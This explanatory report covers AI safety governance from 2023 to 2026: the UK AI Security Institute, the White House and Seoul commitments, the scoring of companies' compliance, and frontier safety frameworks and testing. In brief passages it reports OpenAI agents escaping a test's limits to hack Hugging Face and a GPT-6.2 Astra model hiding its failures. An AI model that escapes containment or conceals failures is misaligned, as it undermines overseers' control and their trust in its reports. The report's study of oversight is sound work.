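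The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, and he published it that afternoon. The prime minister proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for the public good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

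The letter was probably not the origin of the policy, although few technical bodies get such a quick response from a head of government. Prime Minister Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. He told MPs that the intervention came from those conversations as well as from the institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter gave him an official, technical basis for something the government already wanted to do.

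There is less evidence that the institute has influenced developers. They have fixed flaws it found, which Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described to Computer Weekly as a way to fix problems before models are "widely used". No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's findings.

### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle said Labour would make the companies' existing safety commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group ControlAI. By December 2026 the government had done neither.

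Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan about the incident (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body, which Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) describes as one "with teeth". An article in PoliticsHome proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

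In October another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute. Its 18 November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calls the institute's work "invaluable" and lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory power to obtain a model, no duty to report incidents, and no power to stop a release.

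The committee identified three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee. The first is access to models before release, as the White House had just demonstrated. The second is disclosure of incidents by companies, and the third is action when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Even with perfect access, the institute could test a model for months and conclude that it was dangerous, and the developer could still release it the next day.

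The government's main legislation that autumn was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill covers organisations that an AI-assisted attacker might target, but the government's summary mentions no duty on AI developers to submit their models for testing.

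### Would legal powers help?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer count on companies' goodwill and should develop work that does not depend on early access. They suggest that it support Britain's private testing firms and study ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would make the institute less vulnerable, but it would not replace the chance early access gives it to find a flaw before the public has the model.

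ControlAI wants to turn the institute into a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that this would threaten the institute's status as a "trusted, independent technical body". If a tester can fine a company, its engineers may call a lawyer instead of speaking frankly with the tester about how to fix a fault. The institute took a similar position in October, when it said it had no wish to impose requirements.

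This is a good argument against giving the institute enforcement powers, but a weak one against legislation. Parliament could create a separate regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser. The Tony Blair Institute itself favoured a narrow law on frontier AI safety. Such a law could require developers to give the government institute access while leaving penalties to the regulator. Companies might be less frank, since they would know the findings could reach the regulator.

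Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company could then delay its British release or leave the market. Britain would also find it very hard to regulate a model that a company used only inside its American laboratories, where, according to the directors' letter, much of the danger lies.

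Another criticism concerns independence. When the government renamed the institute, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems for defence use before they were ready. She argued that safety evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The UK institute is not, because it does joint research with the companies whose models it tests. Several of its leaders also came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Beaumont answered that developers keep working with the institute because its tests are rigorous and reproducible.

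That answer explains why companies might value the institute, but not whether it would publish findings they disliked. A report that a model is very good at hacking can even serve as an advertisement. The GPT-6.2 Astra findings are better evidence of independence, because OpenAI gained nothing from the news that its model hid failures. They do not rule out less visible restraint, such as delaying a report or softening a sentence. As long as companies control access to their unreleased models, the institute could be fully independent of them only by limiting its tests to what the public can already use, so it has to accept some of this risk to do its job.

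The complaint about the institute's narrower remit is partly right. Kyle replied that other programmes in the department dealt with bias. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of solutions to discrimination, which is useful but quite different from testing an unreleased frontier model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) treats discrimination as a key risk of AI, but the officials with the best access to new models are no longer responsible for looking for it.

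### What became of the international network

The UK institute also helped build the international network of safety institutes. The network's future looked doubtful after the Trump administration kept the US institute's staff away from the Paris summit, but it survived, and by the end of 2025 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its name had dropped the word "safety", as had those of the UK and US institutes. Beaumont presented the change as a commitment to rigorous measurement, and it also made membership easier to defend in Washington.

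Much of the practical cooperation takes place between pairs of countries. The AI Security Institute agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings and work together on testing methods, and the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. The British and American institutes have a memorandum, and they tested Kimi K3 together in July. Institutes that use the Inspect software can also repeat each other's tests without rebuilding them.

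Sharing methods lets a small institute use techniques it lacks the resources to develop alone, but does not give it access to models. On 30 November Burnham offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries, seven weeks after the institute regained early access to American models.

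## How companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

The promises that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 had even weaker backing than the UK institute's memoranda, because no official was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. Outside researchers who later checked 16 companies found public evidence, as of the end of 2024, for just over half of what they had promised.

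### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments:

1. Red-team new models, with outside experts as well as staff, for risks such as biological weapons, cyber attacks, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and other risks with companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from the company's own staff.
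4. Offer outsiders bounties or prizes for reporting weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each major new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

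Four of the commitments directly concern evaluation. The red-teaming commitment covers testing by staff and outside experts, and the bounty commitment covers fault-finding by anyone else. The commitments on information sharing and public reports determine who learns the results.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments first, on 21 July 2023. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined on 26 July 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024), but xAI never signed.

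The July commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 therefore had not committed to red-team it or publish a report on it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best, which made more sense for companies behind the leaders.

Neither version required a company to withhold a dangerous model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the commitments did not specify how red-teaming results should affect a release, or whether outside experts would test the final model or an earlier version. A company could find a serious danger, publish the finding and release the model the same day without violating the text of any of the eight commitments. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google,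 Meta, Microsoft* (2023) also noted that the text did not identify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each. A company scores 1 if its own published documents show that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 if they don't.

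The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies published by 31 December 2024. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more documents, which they read themselves. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company could control its score through what it published. For questions about a particular model, they chose each company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. The American and British institutes had jointly tested both models.

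Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. All four then settled the disagreements. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The initial agreement was therefore better than chance but not especially strong. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. In one, for example, companies promise to protect children, but the text doesn't explain what would count as doing so.

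Every indicator counts equally toward a company's total. Public reporting has seven indicators and bounties have two, so a thorough model report raises the total far more than a good bounty programme does.

### What the scores show

The average score is about 53%, though the figure varies between versions of the paper. An earlier version gives 52.3%, and the journal's web page still has the rounded figure of 52%. The October 2025 conference paper gives 53.3% in its main text and 54% in its abstract. Its group averages are consistent with 53.3%, or 256 out of 480 points, which is five points more than in the earlier version.

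Those five points do not reflect new behaviour by the companies. Palantir received three for the security of model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models and had no weights to protect. The other two came from information sharing. Palantir's three points raised the average for weight security from 16.7% to 22.9%. The conference paper's abstract still gives the average as 17% and lists 11 companies at zero, but Palantir's points reduce that number to ten.

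| Commitment | Indicators | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI's points | Apple's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 3 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 4 | 1 |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% (17% without Palantir's default points) | 2 | 0 |
| Bounties for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 2 | 0 |
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% | 4 | 0 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 5 | 1 |
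| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 3 | 2 |
| Help with society's challenges | 3 | 35% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 53% | 25 (83%) | 4 (13%) |

The conference paper does not give a separate average for every commitment, so the table fills the gaps with figures from the earlier version. Together, the averages in the table match the conference paper's total.

Companies did poorly on red-teaming partly because the indicators require a lot of detail. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk on the White House list. Google narrowly missed the point for this because its report on Gemini did not cover the risks of a model using tools or interacting with other systems. IBM recruited staff volunteers and hired an outside company to attack its models, but it scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators because it published too little about what these groups had tested.

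Even fewer companies scored for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, because of their August 2024 agreements with the US institute. All 16 signers got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium that the institute ran, which is a much smaller commitment than handing over an unreleased model.

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps market the model. Fewer reported the safety tests most relevant to this report. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia published some safety results, but none for chemical, biological or nuclear risks, so they did not get the point for safety evaluations.

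The 92% score for watermarks is misleading. Eight companies received all four points because their flagship models did not produce audio or images. Without those 32 points and Palantir's three points, the companies earned 221 of the remaining 445 points, slightly less than half.

The 34% for bounties has the opposite problem. The White House text let companies either set up a new bounty programme or add AI systems to an existing one. The rubric scores these as two separate indicators, so Google, which extended its existing programme, got only half marks. If either option had been enough for full marks, eight of the 16 companies would have received them and the average would have been 50%.

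### Why the first signers did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the July group's businesses already suited the commitments better.

Inflection signed the commitments in July but scored only 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed in September. The other six July signers averaged 74.4%, and all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it within days of signing the commitments. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information, which would add 6.7 percentage points to its score. But the six members averaged almost 34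 percentage points more than the other ten companies, so most of the gap must have another cause.

The members included the largest developers, which had the staff to write long technical reports and run bounty programmes. Their models were also more powerful, so the commitments about biological weapons and stolen weights were clearly relevant to them. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had less time than the others, but its low score also depended on what it chose to publish.

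### Two scores worked by hand

Apple got four out of 30 points (13.3%), for belonging to the institute's consortium, describing what its models could do, publishing safety research and working on privacy.

To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its own staff had tested for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. Apple's technical report described both manual and automatic red-teaming but did not name the risks they covered, so Apple did not earn the point. If its testers had in fact examined all three areas, one more sentence in the report would have raised Apple's score from 4 to 5 out of 30 (16.7%). Publishing the results as well would have raised it to 6 out of 30 (20%), an increase of half over its actual score without any new testing.

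OpenAI missed five of 30 points, one each for a programme to detect insider threats, a full account of its model's limitations, a description of appropriate uses, evidence of an empowered trust and safety team, and a sustained effort to help the public understand AI. The researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme in OpenAI's own documents, although their entry cites a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". If OpenAI had itself publicly described such a programme, it would have scored 26 out of 30, or 86.7%.

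### Compliance and disclosed compliance

The study therefore measures how much evidence of compliance a company chose to publish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone, and that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did. They defend their method on the grounds that the promises were public and prominent and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

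This defence works better for some commitments than for others. It is clearly right for public reporting, since an unpublished report breaks the promise. The White House text also commits companies to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures", so IBM and Apple can fairly lose points for vague accounts of their red-teaming, at least for models that the commitments covered. A bounty also needs publicity to attract many reports.

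The defence is much weaker for model weights. A company that describes exactly how it protects them may help a thief, and no signer promised to publish such a description. The researchers reply that at least one company had met each weight-security indicator in public, so the others could probably reveal something too. That may well be true, but the low average is still poor evidence that the weights were badly protected, because it mainly shows that outsiders could not tell whether they were.

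The same problem affects scores for cooperation with governments. A signer with an undisclosed testing agreement like xAI's would have scored zero for sharing information with government, even if officials were testing its models every month.

Scores can also be too high, because a company can describe a good procedure and carry it out badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. The later study's rules did not allow press reports to lower a score.

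Transformer's article also casts doubt on two of OpenAI's 25 points. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, citing the company's 2023 announcement of the programme. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI should have scored 23 out of 30, or 76.7%. Stein-Perlman also found that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes technically met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks.

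Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. That assessment fits the leading developers' later scores better than the average for all 16 companies. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it instead tested for autonomous cyber skills, which might be an early sign of the same ability.

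In July 2024, MIT Technology Review also asked the first seven signers what they had done. All but Inflection replied, according to Wang and colleagues. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, bounties and public reporting. Both checks relied on what the companies said about themselves, so agreement between the checks still leaves doubt about what happened inside the companies.

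A high score also doesn't mean the commitments changed anything. The researchers searched for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. They recommend that future signers publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did for each commitment and what they would not otherwise have done. That would be useful, although companies would have a reason to exaggerate how much the commitments changed.

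They also recommend more precise promises that suit each company's business. A rule about securing model weights makes little sense for a company that does not train models, and Palantir's three unearned points show how such a rule can distort a score. In 2024, the White House tried a more tailored approach in separate commitments on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks because they run different services.

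### What happened to the commitments after January 2025

The conference paper came out nine months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but its evidence ends 20 days before the revocation. Its scores are therefore a baseline and cannot show whether companies became less careful or less open afterwards. That would require scoring later documents on the same 30 questions, which nobody appears to have done. A lower score might still have causes other than the revocation, such as stronger competition or greater secrecy about security.

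As Wang and colleagues note, the commitments "were not undone" by the revocation. They were the companies' own promises, so the president could not revoke them. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation has followed, so the promises appear to still stand on their own terms. Their text does not specify whether a state law would end them.

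But the Biden administration, which had asked for the promises, left office. It had called them a first step towards binding obligations and had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The Trump administration seems to have ignored the promises, neither reminding the companies of them nor releasing the companies from them. In September 2026 it obtained a new pledge from six companies instead.

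In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had noticed the change. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

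Anthropic did continue to publish information about its promises. Wang and colleagues had praised one of its web pages for listing all its commitments and matching each to specific actions. By August 2025, Anthropic had a page that grouped the work by theme because its voluntary commitments overlapped. It was still updating the page in July 2026. Grouping by theme avoids repetition, but it makes it harder for a reader to check whether Anthropic has kept a particular promise from 2023.

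## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety testing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. The White House commitments, which the first companies had signed ten months earlier, did not require this. The leading American developers kept testing their models and publishing results after President Trump revoked the reporting rule, but several later weakened their promise to hold back unsafe models.

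### What the signers promised

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It would also say how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights. If no safeguard could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

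Meta went through this sequence in 2026 with a model called Muse Spark. Meta judged that without safeguards the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", which its framework accepts for release. The case appears in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which outside experts grade developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a US nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

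Meta set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough, which the Seoul commitments allow. Companies are expected to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain what part outsiders play, if any, but the commitments give nobody the power to overrule a company. Companies may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information.

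The firmest obligation was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of what they published.

| Record | Signers |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 (11) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
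| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 (1) | xAI |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before the deadline. Several other companies published theirs in the week of the summit. In March, METR (2025) published a comparison of all eleven finished frameworks, so the slowest of those companies was at most seven weeks late. xAI published its final version six months after the deadline.

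The number of signers with frameworks then stopped rising. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signers that had broken the promise, including IBM and Samsung. METR still listed twelve frameworks in December. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute. On the latest evidence, twelve of the twenty signers have kept this promise, which is the easiest one to check.

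A published framework may still omit some of what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six have all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signers had written down everything they had agreed to in Seoul.

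*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks in more detail. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

It is even harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey response. xAI did not answer the next survey, and by June 2026 the institute had changed the label to "in progress". The entry gives no evidence that xAI had dismantled anything.

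### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Leading developers had promised to publish frameworks describing their intentions and system cards reporting results, and they usually did. But three releases in the six months after the revocation caused disputes.

| Model | Released | System card | Dangerous-capability tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April; fuller version 28 April | Few details at first; later weapons, cyber attacks, AI research and deception |
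| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | None with the release |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Weapons, cyber attacks, autonomy and deception |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | None at first; later biology, chemistry, cyber attacks and deception |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Biology, chemistry, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | Same day | Biology, chemistry, cyber attacks and deception |

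Google told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The label is a poor excuse for the delay, because members of the public were already using the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called it.

OpenAI told the same site that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. The Seoul text partly supports this reply, since it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 fell outside the definition, and without a card outsiders had less evidence to check that decision.

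Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. xAI kept the results private for six weeks after the release. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly, which rival companies' staff rarely do.

None of the three companies clearly broke the Seoul commitments, which require transparency but set no deadline for publishing a system card. Google and OpenAI had also signed White House commitments in 2023 to report on major new models, but xAI had not. The delays seem to have been lapses rather than the start of a steady decline, since the later rows of the table show that xAI published its next card on time.

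### What companies tested in 2026

By June 2026, safety testing varied much more between companies than it had changed over time at the leading ones. The Future of Life Institute compared the published tests of nine companies' main models.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber attacks | AI research | Deception or loss of control | Manipulation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
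| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No | Capability score only | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented the result as an achievement rather than a risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments. All three companies had signed a Chinese set of commitments, which asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

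OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.5 is an example of a thorough in-house test. Testers first try to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses or gives up early will look safer than it is. OpenAI gave the model a computer with hacking tools and gave outside researchers a version with fewer refusals. It also allowed many attempts at each task, since a real attacker can keep trying.

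For the hacking challenges, OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimate for *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that solved a challenge only once in 16 runs would score 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. Measured on a single attempt, it would score about 6%. Two companies can therefore report very different figures for equally capable models, and a reader has to check the number of attempts before comparing them.

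OpenAI then compared the results with its thresholds and rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber attacks, a level at which its framework requires strong safeguards before release. It did not choose "Critical", the top level, because the model could not by itself produce complete working attacks on well-defended real systems.

Some decisions rest on much more subjective evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 could not yet automate AI research partly because the official in charge of its framework judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. That official had seen the model at work every day, which is useful, but outsiders cannot repeat such a test. Anthropic also acknowledged that frontier models now solve nearly all of its capture-the-flag hacking challenges, so those challenges can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

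Even the leading companies have gaps in their testing. The expert panel found that none of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the model it assessed, although Google cited preliminary results from an outside laboratory. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing that finishes just before public release is too late to prevent any harm from earlier use inside the company.

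### How the frameworks changed

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under the new version, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and the GPT-5.5 system card reports no tests of manipulation.

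The provision is defensible because withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers protects fewer people if criminals can already get it from a competitor's product. But a second source can still make an attack easier, especially if that model is better or cheaper. The provision also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. One of the institute's reviewers saw the same weakness in "all the developers", who need not apply their rules strictly when their competitors don't.

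Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if others don't. The policy, first published in September 2023, had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

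Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, tests that often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and high-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

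The argument about pace is plausible, but Anthropic knew about competition when it made the original promise. The promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did. One reviewer judged that withdrawing it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies were now planning to release systems even if they were demonstrably unsafe. That is an overstatement, since OpenAI's framework, for example, still requires safeguards before the company releases a model rated "High". Anthropic is not known to have paused development under its earlier policy, so it is unclear whether the old promise would have held under pressure.

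The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to weaken before governments had established a lasting alternative.

These changes are hard to reconcile with the plain promise in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks stay too high. But the signers also wrote that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly, and this provision covers the paragraph containing the promise not to deploy. A company can therefore argue that it has revised its approach without breaking its commitments.

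In other respects the frameworks became more demanding. Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. In its April 2026 version, Meta added loss of control and promised to publish a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic's new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not the company releases a model.

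In March 2026, Anthropic also had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements. It covers cyber attacks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer sets a threshold, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's compliance framework but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

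### Whether the grades rose or fell

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available series because it has graded companies four times since November 2024. For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six subjects. Seven outside experts then graded the subjects they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each subject, then averaged the six subject grades. An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0 and so on, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

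The table shows three of the four editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
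| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba | – | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three leading companies improved between the first edition and December 2025, a period that includes almost all of President Trump's first year back in office. They have changed little since then. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little, because its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The declines of xAI and DeepSeek are larger. Each scored at least 1.0 in December, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

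Not all of this reflects safety testing, which is covered mostly by one of the six grades, risk assessment. The 2026 edition added indicators for military work and real-world incidents, and reviewers harshly criticised xAI over sexual images its chatbot had produced. xAI also left the survey unanswered for the first time. Some of the improvement in 2025 may reflect better disclosure. When the institute published the December edition, Cumming (2025) noted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time.

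The institute isn't neutral. Axios points out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators rewards a company for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, and another rewards it for answering the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no dangerous-capability tests, since an open model is as easy to test as a closed one and harder to withdraw after release.

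The institute's opinions affect how high the grades are more than they affect the gaps between companies. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B, but it would still have found five areas of testing in Anthropic's system card and none in DeepSeek's.

### Government pressure, competition and new law

In-house testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not become less thorough after January 2025, which suggests that government pressure was not the main reason for it. The three disputed releases of 2025 are consistent with companies feeling less watched. But OpenAI had reportedly squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024, when President Biden was still in office, and the revoked order required only reports to the government, not public system cards. Several of the signers that never published a framework are Chinese or European, so the change of US president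 is unlikely to explain why they didn't.

Competition explains the weaker pause commitments better, because the companies wrote it into their rules. OpenAI's provision applies when a competitor releases something dangerous, and Anthropic's policy takes account of whether others are pausing. In mid-2026 both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Companies have a motive to blame competitors for decisions that also suit their shareholders. But only governments could realistically meet the conditions these two set, so the lack of government pressure mattered here, even though companies kept testing without it.

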